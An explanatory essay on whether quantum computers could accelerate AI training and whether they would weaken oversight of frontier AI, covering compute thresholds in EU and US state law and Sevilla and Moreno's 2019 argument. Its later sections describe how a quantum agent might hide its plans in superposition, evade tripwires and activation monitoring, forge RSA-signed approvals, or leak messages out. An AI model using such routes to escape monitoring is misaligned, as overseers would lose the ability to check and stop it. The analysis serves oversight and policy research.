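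Some parts of AI development resemble a search. Developers try out different hyperparameters, such as the size of each training step, and a program that learns by trial and error compares possible actions. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a quantum computer is about 10¹³ times slower than conventional hardware for the same money. Its gates are about 1,000 times slower than ordinary operations, error correction slows it by another factor of 100, and a dollar buys about 100 million times as much parallel work on graphics chips. A quadratic speedup makes up for this only if the search covers at least 10²⁶ options.

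Even if hardware improves as they forecast, a hyperparameter search would need about 10²⁴ experiments, and the largest one they know of had several hundred. Training the same model twice can also give slightly different results, which matters because Grover's algorithm easily fails if its test is unreliable.

### The break-even time

The 2020 Google paper gives a formula for the running time beyond which a quadratic speedup makes a quantum computer faster than ordinary ones. In it, the quantum computer makes M tests that take time q each, while ordinary computers make M² tests that take time c each, shared among P processors. Both finish at the same time when M = Pq/c, after a time of Pq²/c.

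In the paper's most favourable example, a test needs 100 Toffoli gates, each taking 170 microseconds. The quantum computer's time per test, q, is therefore 17 milliseconds, while an ordinary processor's, c, is 33 nanoseconds. The quantum computer breaks even with one ordinary processor after 2.4 hours, but it takes most of a year to break even with 3,000.

Because q is squared, faster gates shorten the break-even time considerably. At the newer rate of 150,000 gates a second, the quantum computer in the same example breaks even with 3,000 processors in about 11 hours. The paper's more realistic example, a common optimisation method called simulated annealing, needs about 2,600 gates for a step that an ordinary processor completes in 7 nanoseconds. Break-even would still take four years at the newer rate. The 2020 conclusion therefore looks weaker for tests that need very little computation,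 but it still holds for realistic ones.

A quartic speedup would help far more, although nobody has found one for training a neural network. It would reduce a trillion steps to a thousand, and by Babbush and colleagues' formula the favourable example would break even against 3,000 processors in about 20 seconds, even with the slow gates of 2020.

Running a finished model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about N³ steps with the usual classical method and about N² with a quantum method, for a fixed accuracy. At a width of 16,000, typical of a very large language model, the quantum method reduces the number of steps by a factor of at most 16,000. Another quantum method speeds up attention, the step in which a language model compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the others. If each of a million tokens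 mattered to only 100 others, the speedup would be a factor of roughly 100. Neither speedup comes close to offsetting a slowdown of 10¹³.

### Solving equations with HHL

Most claims of exponential speedups in machine learning go back to HHL, an algorithm that Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published in 2009. It solves systems of linear equations, such as 3x + y = 4 and x + 3y = 0.

The coefficients form a small matrix that multiplies (1, 1) by 4 and (1, −1) by 2. The right-hand side, (4, 0), is the sum of 2 × (1, 1) and 2 × (1, −1). Dividing the first part by 4 and the second by 2 gives the solution, 0.5 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (1.5, −0.5). HHL does the same with amplitudes. It starts with the right-hand side stored in qubits, finds the multiplier for each part, and divides by it. Twenty qubits have about a million amplitudes, enough for a million unknowns, and the number of steps grows only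 with the logarithm of the number of unknowns.

This works only if each equation contains few unknowns, the largest multiplier is not too many times the smallest, and the machine can load the equations quickly.

The solution is hard to read out. In the example, a measurement gives "x" nine times out of ten and "y" one time in ten, because 1.5² is nine times 0.5². Estimating the sizes of x and y takes many runs of the whole algorithm, and y's negative sign can't be recovered from these measurements. Recovering all N unknowns takes at least on the order of N runs, which eliminates the exponential gain. HHL is therefore useful for getting a summary of the solution, such as a weighted total, but a developer usually wants all the weights of a model.

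Loading the data is just as serious a problem. A language model's training set can contain 10 trillion tokens. At 150,000 gates a second, a quantum computer that used only one gate per token would take about two years to read the set once. Many proposals avoid this by assuming a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let the machine look up many stored items in superposition. A survey cited by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that a reliable QRAM may be as hard to build as the quantum computer itself, or impossible. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) say in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that the ordinary processors needed to operate a QRAM could often solve the original problem themselves.

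### A proposal to train large models

In 2024 Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed a way to train a neural network with a version of HHL, in a number of steps that grows only with a power of the logarithm of the model's size. Training is nonlinear because the gradient depends on the weights in complicated ways. The proposal makes it linear by treating powers and products of the weights as extra unknowns. If the rule for updating a weight w contains w², for example, one can rename w² as v and write an equation for v too. That equation contains still higher powers, so the method cuts the list off at some point, which introduces a small error. The equations for all the training steps then form one linear system. With a million weights and products of up to three of them, each training step has about 10¹⁸ unknowns, which fit in about 60 qubits.

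The error from cutting the list short is sure to stay limited, however long training lasts, if each training step is small enough and the model's own errors, plotted against its weights, form a surface that curves upward in every direction, like a bowl. Typical neural networks do not have such a surface, but a developer could still control the error from the shortened list over a limited number of steps, for example by making each step smaller or keeping higher powers in the list. The method also needs a model in which almost all the weights are zero.

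Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, assumed a bowl-shaped surface and mostly zero weights, and calculated the full cost. For 100 training steps and 100 non-zero weights, they found these break-even points:

| What the comparison counts | Weights in the model | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations once | About 1,000 | 10⁹ seconds (32 years) |
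| Also loading the data and reading out the solution | About a million | 10¹⁹ seconds (300 billion years) |
| The whole process, against ordinary training | About 10²¹ | Over 10²⁰ seconds (3 trillion years) |

The jump from the first row to the second comes from reading out the result. Each measurement destroys the state, and recovering 100 weights to within 1 per cent takes about 10 billion runs. In the third row the problem is the gradient, which an ordinary computer has to calculate before the quantum computer can start. That work grows in proportion to the size of the model, as it does in ordinary training. The quantum method needs one gradient where ordinary training needs 100, so it could be at most about 100 times faster, however large the model.

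Wolf and colleagues assume that the ordinary computer performs only a billion operations a second, far fewer than one AI chip, and that the quantum gates are several hundred times faster than in Google's estimate. Both assumptions favour the quantum computer. But they also had to give it an older equation solver, because nobody has published a full estimate of the resources needed for the better one in the 2024 proposal. If the hidden constant factors were equal, the better solver would be about 400,000 times faster, but break-even would still take millions of years.

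A model with 100 non-zero weights would also be useless as a language model. If a tenth of the weights are non-zero, the quantum method never gains an advantage over classical methods in the calculation once reading out the result is included.

### How classical algorithms caught up

In 2016 two researchers published a quantum algorithm for recommending films that was exponentially faster than any known classical one. Two years later Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that was nearly as good.

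The quantum algorithm assumed that the viewers' ratings were already stored so that the machine could load them as the amplitudes of a quantum state. Measuring that state picks a rating with a probability proportional to its square. From a row containing 6 and 8, it picks the 8 in 64 per cent of cases. Tang realised that an ordinary computer can draw such samples too if its data are similarly organised. A few patterns of taste explain most people's ratings, so a modest number of sampled rows and columns is enough to build a small approximation of the whole table. The ordinary computer can then recommend films from that approximation, which means the exponential gain had come from the way the data were stored.

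Tang and others later found similar methods for clustering, finding the main patterns in a dataset, and solving some systems of linear equations. These methods work when a few patterns explain most of the data, so they do not remove HHL's advantage on sparse equations without such patterns. Because of these methods, a fair comparison now has to give the ordinary computer equally convenient access to the data.

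### Trained circuits and barren plateaus

A trained quantum circuit resembles a neural network whose weights are angles. The data go in as rotations of the qubits, further gates rotate the qubits by adjustable angles, and the average of many measurements is the prediction. An ordinary computer then adjusts the angles to reduce the prediction error. Small circuits of this kind are popular with researchers because they can run on today's machines without error correction. But a 2024 benchmarking study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found that they had little or no advantage over ordinary models.

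Training these circuits gets harder as they grow. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that in large, randomly chosen circuits the gradient is almost zero nearly everywhere, which they called a barren plateau. Each prediction averages over so many amplitudes that changing one angle hardly affects it. If, for example, the gradient halved with each added qubit, it would be about 10⁻¹⁵ at 50 qubits, and telling it apart from random variation in the measurements would take about 10³⁰ runs. Circuits with a special structure can avoid the plateaus, but many of them are simple enough for an ordinary computer to simulate.

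Even without plateaus, computing gradients takes more work on a quantum computer. A neural network gets the gradient for all its weights from one backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as running the model forward. The usual method for quantum circuits requires running the circuit at two or more settings for every angle and measuring each setting many times. A circuit with a billion angles would need at least two billion settings for one training step.

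None of this proves that quantum neural networks cannot work. Ordinary neural networks succeeded long before anyone could explain why. Researchers also cannot yet test large quantum circuits, because the machines to run them do not exist and simulating them becomes impossible beyond a few dozen qubits.

### Quantum optimisation

Training is a form of optimisation, so a better quantum optimiser might help. One existing machine, D-Wave's quantum annealer, looks for good answers by letting a physical system settle into a low-energy state. *Quantum sequel of neural network training* (2025) reports that the effort of training neural networks grows more slowly with problem size on such a machine than with classical methods. This is weak evidence that an annealer would outperform classical training at the size of a frontier model.

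The most discussed recent method is decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), which Jordan, Shutty and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry*. Their main example has 520 positions, each with a list of allowed values that covers about half of the numbers from 0 to 520. The task is to find a polynomial with about 260 coefficients whose values, as remainders after division by 521, are allowed at as many positions as possible. The best fast classical method they found picks allowed values at 260 positions and fits a polynomial through them. The polynomial's values at about half of the other 260 positions are also allowed by chance, which brings the total to 75 per cent of all positions.

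DQI satisfies about 93 per cent of the positions. It uses a Fourier transform to prepare a quantum state in which polynomials that satisfy more positions have larger amplitudes. To prepare that state, the machine must solve a decoding problem like the one a CD player solves when a disc is scratched, and fast methods for this are well known. Jordan and colleagues estimate that the most demanding part would need about 9,000 logical qubits and 100 million Toffoli gates, which would take about 11 minutes at Google's rate. This is more than six times the number of logical qubits in Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048, but it is far closer to feasible than any of the training proposals.

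The advantage seems to depend on this algebraic structure. Jordan and colleagues also tried DQI on a less structured problem, with 50,000 constraints and 31,216 variables, that they had tuned to favour DQI. It satisfied 83.1 per cent of the constraints, while a quick run of simulated annealing satisfied 76.4 per cent. The team then wrote a special-purpose classical program that reached 88 per cent in seven minutes.

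In September 2025, *On the Complexity of Decoded Quantum Interferometry* still described proving an advantage over classical algorithms as an open problem. Kramer, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2026) proved one for a modified version of the polynomial problem in *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry*. Their proof counts how many times an algorithm must check whether a value is allowed. To get noticeably above 65 per cent, a classical algorithm needs a number of checks that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The proof does not rule out a shortcut for a classical algorithm that sees the complete lists. In *Exponential quantum advantages for decoded quantum interferometry in the streaming setting*, Wu and Yang (2026) proved an advantage in memory use for data that arrive one item at a time.

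The results are less encouraging for problems without such structure. In *No Exponential Quantum Advantage for Decoded Quantum Interferometry with Local Quantum Decoders* (2026), Augustino, Chakrabarti and colleagues studied random problems in which each constraint involves only a few variables. They expect no exponential speedup from decoders that work out each symbol from its neighbours, the kind commonly used for such problems. Only a decoder that uses more distant information could still provide one. Parekh found no advantage for MaxCut, a standard problem about dividing a network into two groups (cited in *Approximate sampling from decoded quantum interferometry via Markov chain Monte Carlo methods*, 2026).

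Nobody has shown how to turn the training of a language model into the kind of polynomial problem that DQI handles well. DQI is therefore good evidence that quantum computers may have uses beyond code-breaking and chemistry, but it gives little reason to think they will train AI models.

### An advantage on ordinary data, but in memory

Zhao and colleagues make the strongest recent claim about ordinary data. They prove that a very small quantum computer can sort items into two classes, find the main pattern in a dataset or solve linear equations as the data stream in. An ordinary computer processing the same stream would need exponentially more memory. The proof relies on no unproved assumption about which problems are hard.

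Their method replaces QRAM with many small rotations. Suppose each possible item has a label of 0 or 1, and the machine needs to reverse the sign of the amplitude of every item labelled 1. Each time such an item arrives, the machine rotates that item's amplitude by a tiny angle and discards the item. Once an item has arrived enough times, its rotations add up to about half a turn, which reverses the sign. The quantum computer can then query the whole dataset without having stored it.

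In simulations with film reviews and data on gene activity in single cells, the method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, while ordinary methods needed between 10,000 and a million times as many stored numbers. The researchers did not use a quantum computer, and they predicted the method's accuracy from their proofs because nobody can simulate such deep circuits on 60 qubits. The memory saving also matters less in practice than it sounds, because even 60 million numbers take up only 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which fits easily on a phone.

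The method usually does not save time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory to store the data takes a comparable number of steps and may well finish sooner, because its operations are faster. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) points out that the algorithm uses up a fresh batch of samples each time it consults the data. The total number of samples grows with the number of possible items and with the square of the number of consultations. With a million items, 100 consultations and an allowed error of 0.1, the algorithm would need about 10¹¹ samples, ignoring constant factors. At one gate per sample, that would take about eight days, while a laptop could store the million items in well under a second.

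In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) tried to adapt the method to match DNA sequences on existing quantum computers. These machines generally cannot accept new data during a calculation, so he prepared the circuits in advance on an ordinary computer. The circuits were still too deep to run. Preparing them in advance also loses the guaranteed memory saving, because the ordinary computer has to store them.

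The method might be useful where data arrive too fast to store, for example in a particle collider. But AI developers keep their training data and go through it repeatedly.

### The Danish experiment

In September 2025, *Science* published an experiment from the Technical University of Denmark that took 15 minutes, compared with an estimated 20 million years for a classical approach. The experiment showed a real quantum advantage in learning, but the researchers used it to learn a pattern of noise in a quantum system.

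In *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform*, Liu, Brunel and colleagues (2025) randomly disturbed light in 100 successive time slots and tried to work out the statistical pattern of the disturbances. Each disturbance changed two properties of the light that the uncertainty principle prevents anyone from measuring precisely at the same time. The team therefore produced pairs of entangled beams, sent one beam of each pair through the disturbance, kept the other as a reference and measured the two together. Because the beams' fluctuations are linked, comparing them cancels much of the quantum noise.

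The task took about 10 million samples with entanglement and an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁸ without it, which would take more than 20 million years to collect at the same rate. The team extrapolated the second figure from smaller tests of one particular method. For a comparison it could prove, the team used a game in which the experimenter must identify which of two families a disturbance belongs to. With 120 time slots and 100,000 samples, the entangled version was right 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Any method without entanglement would need at least 1.6 × 10¹⁴ samples to do as well, which would take more than 600 years to measure.

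The experiment compared optical measurements with and without entanglement, so it did not test a quantum computer against an AI chip. It also avoided the loading problem, because the data were already in quantum form. The same idea could improve sensors and help physicists characterise quantum devices. A company training a model on text would have no comparable quantum data.

### What could still change

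Optimists point out that people have designed quantum algorithms for three decades without a large machine to test them on. With reliable machines, researchers could try thousands of ideas and keep whatever works, as they did with neural networks. Progress in graphics chips might also stall in the 2030s. For a quadratic speedup, every tenfold reduction in the quantum slowdown makes the problem size at which a quantum computer breaks even a hundred times smaller. AI models have already designed smaller quantum circuits for breaking codes and might also find better learning algorithms. But they could equally well find classical shortcuts like Tang's.

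These are good reasons to keep funding the research, but not to expect a sudden jump in AI capability when the first code-breaking quantum computer appears. That machine would have perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 logical qubits and slow gates, and it would not improve any known training method.

A working QRAM would be a reason to reconsider part of this assessment. AI developers group similar documents to remove duplicates and choose good training data. With QRAM, a quantum method called q-means could do this grouping in a number of steps that hardly grows with the size of the dataset, provided the data fall into clear groups. However, q-means would still need to outperform the classical sampling methods.

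A complete resource estimate for training a dense network on a quantum computer would matter more. It would have to start from ordinary data, end with usable weights, include error correction, and show the quantum computer beating a large cluster of AI chips within about a year of running time. An experiment could be equally convincing, even without a proof. If a quantum model with about 100 logical qubits beat the best ordinary model on a standard language or image task at the same cost, and its lead grew as engineers added qubits, forecasts of AI progress would have to account for quantum hardware.

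## Whether quantum computing would weaken oversight of frontier training

If a quantum computer could train an equally capable model in far fewer steps than ordinary chips, its developer might legally avoid the compute thresholds in European and American AI law. No known quantum algorithm can do this for a large model, but the wording of the laws would allow it. If an AI system itself ran on qubits, overseers would also be unable to watch the calculation without disturbing it.

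### Why governments count computation

Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, so a government cannot easily track who has them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware is much easier to govern. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power. Hardware is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Regulators can measure computing power by counting chips and multiplying by their speed. A few companies also control the supply. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines behind the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and NVIDIA had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips when the paper appeared.

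A cluster of 30,000 AI chips could perform 10²⁶ training operations in about three months. Sastry and colleagues give a power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for a system of eight H100s. At that rate, the cluster would draw 38 megawatts, not counting networking or cooling, or about as much as 30,000 American homes use.

An owner could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite pictures do not show whether the chips are training a model or running a shop's website. Regulators therefore need developers and cloud companies to report what they do. A 2023 US executive order required such reports, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The thresholds discussed here come from EU and US state law.

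### What the laws count

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Article 3(67) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's guidelines cite (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025), defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (see also Law Insider, *floating-point operation definition*). A floating-point number is an integer multiplied by a power of a fixed base. For example, a computer can store 0.75 as 3 × 2⁻².

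California's threshold is 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same unit and counts the same stages. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It requires developers of models above the threshold to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

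| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Unit | Floating-point operations | Integer or floating-point operations | Integer or floating-point operations |
| Can a model below the threshold qualify? | Yes, on its capabilities or impact | No | No |
| Provision for updating the law | The Commission can amend the thresholds | Annual recommendations to the legislature | Annual report from 2028, which can recommend changes |

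New York's earlier bill used a broader definition. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" at a computing cost of over $100 million, according to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Because the bill listed integer and floating-point operations only as examples, other kinds of operation could also have counted, possibly including quantum gates. The final version uses California's narrower wording.

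### Whether a quantum gate is an operation

Under the EU definition, a quantum gate is almost certainly not a floating-point operation. The gate changes amplitudes, which are physical properties of the qubits. These can be described with numbers, but the machine does not store them as integers and exponents.

California and New York also count integer operations, which leaves more room for argument. A single Toffoli gate flips one bit, so it hardly qualifies, but 32 of them can add two 33-bit integers, which looks like an integer operation. However, the qubits may hold many integers at once. If a court counted the addition separately for each integer, one addition on 87 qubits could count as 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so a step lasting a few milliseconds would put a training run over the threshold.

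Counting each gate as one operation gives an equally useless answer. Google's estimate for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography implies a rate of 150,000 Toffoli gates a second. At that rate, a quantum computer would need about 20 trillion years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Neither count indicates how capable the model is, which is what the threshold is for.

### What a hybrid run would report

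A more plausible quantum training run would be a hybrid, in which ordinary chips do most of the work and send certain steps to a quantum computer. Suppose a model would normally take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a quantum computer could somehow replace two-thirds of them. The developer would report the remaining 4 × 10²⁵, which is below the thresholds in California and New York but four times the EU's. The quantum computer would have to replace more than nine-tenths of the operations to bring the model below the EU threshold too.

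The developer could also count the operations that ordinary processors perform to correct the quantum computer's errors, but these would add little. In Gidney's million-qubit design, roughly half the qubits are measured every microsecond. If processing each measurement took 1,000 ordinary operations, which is only a guess, the total would be about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, comparable to one AI chip. At that rate, reaching 10²⁵ operations would take more than 600 years.

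The result could depend on how the developer estimates the total. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's research centre, distinguishes hardware-based from parameter-based methods. A hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their useful speed and the running time, which gives 4 × 10²⁵ operations in the example. A common parameter-based estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. For a model with a trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens, it gives the full 1.2 × 10²⁶ regardless of the hardware.

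An inspector who compared the two figures would notice that the reported one was only a third of what the model's size suggests. This would be a reason to question the developer, which the inspector could do without knowing anything about quantum computing. It would not prove that the developer had used a quantum computer, because some ordinary models use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

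### Finding a hidden quantum computer

The properties that make AI chips easy to govern apply only partly to quantum computers:

| Property | AI chips | Quantum computers |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Tens of megawatts or more for a frontier run | Unknown at full size, but small machines are easy to hide |
| Excludable | The owner or cloud provider can refuse access | The same, with very few owners |
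| Measurable | Operations per second | No single measure, since qubits, error rates and speed all matter |
| Concentrated supply | A few companies make the essential parts | Few makers, but competing designs use different parts |

A superconducting quantum computer with about 100 qubits draws very roughly 25 kilowatts today, much of it to keep the chip close to absolute zero. If power use grew in proportion to the number of qubits, a million-qubit machine would draw about 250 megawatts and be as conspicuous as a large data centre. Its builders would want to reduce that greatly, and a hundredfold improvement would bring it down to 2.5 megawatts, about as much as a factory uses, which a satellite could easily miss. Atomic machines might be even harder to spot because they cool their atoms with lasers and don't need a giant refrigerator.

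Purchases and hiring could reveal more than satellite images do. The essay from Stanford Law School lists cryogenic engineering, specialised supply chains and accumulated expertise as barriers to entry, and each leaves traces. A government that bought many ultra-cold refrigerators and hired many of the field's few specialists would struggle to hide the project. Tracking purchases and hiring would work less well for quantum computers built from atoms, because many ordinary laboratories also buy lasers and vacuum chambers.

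A hidden quantum computer would therefore probably be harder to detect than a hidden data centre, but it would not hide a training run. In the hybrid example, the remaining 4 × 10²⁵ operations would still require 12,000 AI chips running for about three months and drawing 15 megawatts. A secret code-breaking machine is a greater concern for inspectors, because it could be used to forge the signed reports from declared chips.

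### Export controls on quantum computers

The United States was considering export controls on quantum hardware when Sastry and colleagues published their paper in early 2024. That September, the Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring licences. Whether a quantum computer needs one depends on its number of physical qubits and its error rate on two-qubit operations. Machines with 34 qubits, the smallest covered, need a licence only if their error rate is at most 0.01 per cent. For machines with 100 to 199 qubits, the limit is 0.1 per cent, which only the best superconducting processors approach. Machines with 2,000 or more qubits need a licence whatever their error rate. The rule also covers certain ultra-cold refrigerators, amplifiers and other components.

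Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and Spain adopted similar controls at around the same time. Governments usually agree on such lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it requires consensus and Russia is a member, so these countries acted separately. The EU added quantum computers to its common list of dual-use goods in November 2025.

These lists show that a rule can describe quantum computers in suitable units, without converting gates into floating-point operations. They are less useful for overseeing AI training because they cover transfers of machines, parts, software and know-how to foreigners, so a company can build a quantum computer domestically and train any model on it. Renting time on a machine over the internet also generally does not count as exporting the machine. A government would at least learn from a licence application who was buying the hardware.

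### Sevilla and Moreno's argument

Regulators count computation from outside, while alignment researchers want to know whether an AI system is safe to run. Sevilla and Moreno disagreed about whether current alignment research would still be useful if advanced AI depended on quantum computers, and wrote their 2019 paper to settle the question. They reduce quantum computing to three rules of thumb.

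The first is called speedup. An ordinary computer could do anything a quantum computer can, given exponentially more time, and the quantum computer's advantage is usually only quadratic. The second, obfuscation, is that nobody can efficiently read the state of a quantum computer while it is running. The third, isolation, is that a quantum computer cannot affect the outside world without losing at least part of its superposition, the combination of many possible values it is working on.

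Sevilla and Moreno argue from the speedup rule that quantum computing will not solve the main problems of alignment. Research on a problem typically begins with a precise statement of it, moves on to a solution that works in theory, and ends with one that is fast enough to use. For chess, this took from Claude Shannon's 1950 paper to IBM's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. Quantum computing has helped only with the last stage. For example, mathematicians had a precise statement of the factoring problem long before Shor found a fast quantum method for solving it. In Sevilla and Moreno's view, alignment researchers had not yet agreed on a precise statement of their problem.

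They therefore expect quantum computers to provide more computation, not new kinds of algorithm or new ideas about intelligence. They apply the same reasoning to AI capabilities, but worry that extra computation might let developers use brute-force search where they would otherwise have to understand what they were designing, which could make the resulting systems more opaque. Developers have since built very opaque systems using only ordinary chips.

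Sevilla and Moreno acknowledge exceptions to the claim about new ideas. Tang found a fast classical method for recommending films by studying a quantum one. But this was a better solution to a problem people had already stated, so it fits their account of how quantum computing helps.

They next divide safety work into incentive design and active oversight. Incentive design means building an agent that has good reasons to behave well, and those reasons do not depend on the hardware. Active oversight means monitoring an agent that may be unsafe and stopping it if something looks wrong, which the obfuscation rule could make harder. Most of the work in the three research agendas they review concerns incentives, and they conclude that quantum computing mattered little to alignment research at the time.

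The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a design is already unsafe if it relies on the agent lacking exponentially more computing power. Almost all computer security relies on attackers lacking that much power. For example, an AI company might require a signed approval before an agent can change a server. If the approval uses an RSA signature, an agent with a quantum computer capable of factoring large enough numbers could forge it. Post-quantum signatures should prevent this attack, but the example shows that safety engineers cannot always ignore the hardware available to an agent.

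### Why looking changes the result

An overseer cannot freely inspect a quantum computation while it runs, because reading a qubit can change the result. In a one-qubit example, the qubit starts at 0 and a gate gives the values 0 and 1 equal amplitudes. Applying the same gate again makes the two contributions to 1 cancel and the two contributions to 0 add up, so the final reading is always 0. If an overseer reads the qubit between the two gates, the reading is 0 or 1 at random and the other amplitude disappears. The contributions to 1 then no longer cancel at the second gate, and the final reading is 1 half the time.

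The overseer cannot get around this by copying the qubit first. A copier that turned 0 into 00 and 1 into 11 would turn an equal combination of 0 and 1 into a combination of 00 and 11. The two qubits would then always give the same reading, whereas independent copies would sometimes read 01 or 10. The qubits are therefore linked, and reading one disturbs the other.

The overseer can rerun the calculation many times, stopping it at the same point each time, but the number of runs needed to reconstruct the full state is at least proportional to the number of amplitudes. For 20 qubits that is about a million runs, which would take 23 years at 12 minutes each. For 50 qubits it would take longer than the age of the universe.

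Narrower checks take much less work. If the overseer knows what a suspicious state looks like and can prepare one, the swap test can measure how similar the program's state is to it. An answer accurate to about 1 per cent takes on the order of 10,000 repetitions, however many qubits there are. A measurement also does not disturb a state if its result was already certain, which is why error correction can compare neighbouring qubits without disrupting the calculation. An overseer could therefore build specific checks into a quantum program in advance, but could not search its state afterwards for anything unusual.

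The Stanford essay overstates the difficulty when it calls audit trails for quantum AI physically impossible. An auditor could keep the list of gates, the inputs, the outputs and the ordinary software that chose them, and the essay itself predicts that regulators will demand such records. In 2018 the computer scientist Urmila Mahadev showed how to use an ordinary computer to check that a quantum computer had carried out a computation correctly. Her method relies on the difficulty of learning with errors, the family of problems on which ML-KEM is based. It can verify that the machine ran the requested program, but not that the program was safe.

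### Where quantum computing might matter to alignment

Sevilla and Moreno list four possible exceptions to their conclusion. One concerns tripwires, which raise an alarm or stop an agent that tries to tamper with its own reward. A tripwire that needs to read the agent's internal state may fail if part of that state is in qubits. An agent could also hide its plans with ordinary encryption, but that would look suspicious if it had no other reason to encrypt anything. A quantum agent's use of superposition would look less suspicious, because superposition is a normal part of its work.

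One proposal is to put a tripwire inside the quantum program. An extra qubit would switch to 1 in any branch of the calculation where the agent did something forbidden, and further gates would freeze that branch. The overseer would then check whether the flag had switched in any branch. If the flagged branches had a combined probability of one in a million, reading the flag directly would take about a million runs to catch one. Amplitude estimation, a quantum method, would need on the order of a thousand steps. Ignoring such rare branches would be risky because later steps could amplify them, just as Grover's algorithm amplifies a single right answer. Someone would also have to define the forbidden behaviour precisely enough to turn it into gates, which is hard on any computer.

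Two of the exceptions would help the overseer if the overseer had a quantum computer and the agent did not. In adversarial blinding, the overseer hides how the reward works so that the agent cannot exploit it. A quantum computer can produce random patterns that an ordinary computer cannot efficiently reproduce, and a reward based on them might be harder to game. In informed oversight, the overseer must check an agent's behaviour without needing ever more effort as the agent improves. A quantum computer might quickly run checks that would take the agent exponentially long.

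Sevilla and Moreno doubt that anyone could reliably keep an agent away from quantum computers while verifying it, and online rental of these machines makes this even harder.

The last exception is the detection of side effects, which are unexpected actions in the outside world. Such an action destroys some superposition, so an overseer might be able to detect it by checking whether the superposition is intact. This check has two limits: part of a quantum state can have a definite value for reasons unrelated to a side effect, and the check itself may destroy superposition. A quantum computer also does not confine an agent, which can send a message out by giving up part of its superposition.

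### What has changed since 2019

Sevilla and Moreno gave obfuscation little weight partly because active oversight was rare in 2019, but it is no longer rare. Researchers record a model's internal activations as it runs and look for patterns, such as those linked to deception. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check it for signs of problems.

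Both methods work because ordinary memory is easy to copy. A researcher can save 16,000 internal values from one layer of a model without changing the model's answer. A quantum model could hold those values as the amplitudes of 14 qubits. But recovering them would take at least on the order of 16,000 runs, which would make much of today's research on model internals impractical.

Written reasoning would be less affected, because text is ordinary data even if a quantum computer produces it. The overseer could still read all of it but would find it harder to check whether it matched the calculation behind it.

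None of this affects a model that runs on ordinary chips and uses a quantum computer as a tool. Overseers can still read the model's internals, its reasoning, the circuit it submits and the answer it gets back. Only the intermediate quantum state is hidden. Sevilla and Moreno left open whether future systems would be quantum agents or ordinary agents with quantum tools. Current research strongly suggests the latter, since nobody has a practical way to run a large language model on qubits. Developers could lose the benefit of written reasoning much sooner, and without quantum hardware, if they trained models to reason in internal numbers instead of words.

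### The case for writing rules now

The Stanford author argues that the current concentration of quantum hardware is an opportunity, because rules written for a few companies now could serve as templates later. A broader argument is that a law should not depend on one type of hardware. Legislatures are slow to update laws, and a phrase such as "or equivalent computation" would be easy to add.

The phrase would be hard to apply, however. It could mean the number of operations that the best method on an ordinary computer would need to train an equally capable model, but that number can drop abruptly when someone finds a better method. Tang's classical method, for example, eliminated the exponential gap between quantum and ordinary computers on that task. Under an equivalence rule, a similar discovery could suddenly reduce a model's official size even though the model had not changed.

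Computing cost would be a more stable measure than the number of operations. New York's earlier bill required both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, but a law could treat either as sufficient. A cost threshold would cover quantum computers, leased chips and hardware that nobody has invented yet. It would miss developers who got their computing cheaply, and it would give companies a reason to move costs to other budgets.

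The EU already has a better safeguard. Its Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models with high-impact capabilities, even if the model is below the threshold. The Commission can also amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. A quantum-trained model would therefore not escape the EU's rules merely because nobody could count its operations. However, capabilities can be tested only once a model exists, while a computing threshold can identify a risky run before it starts. Sastry and colleagues stress that a model can be dangerous inside the company developing it, before any release.

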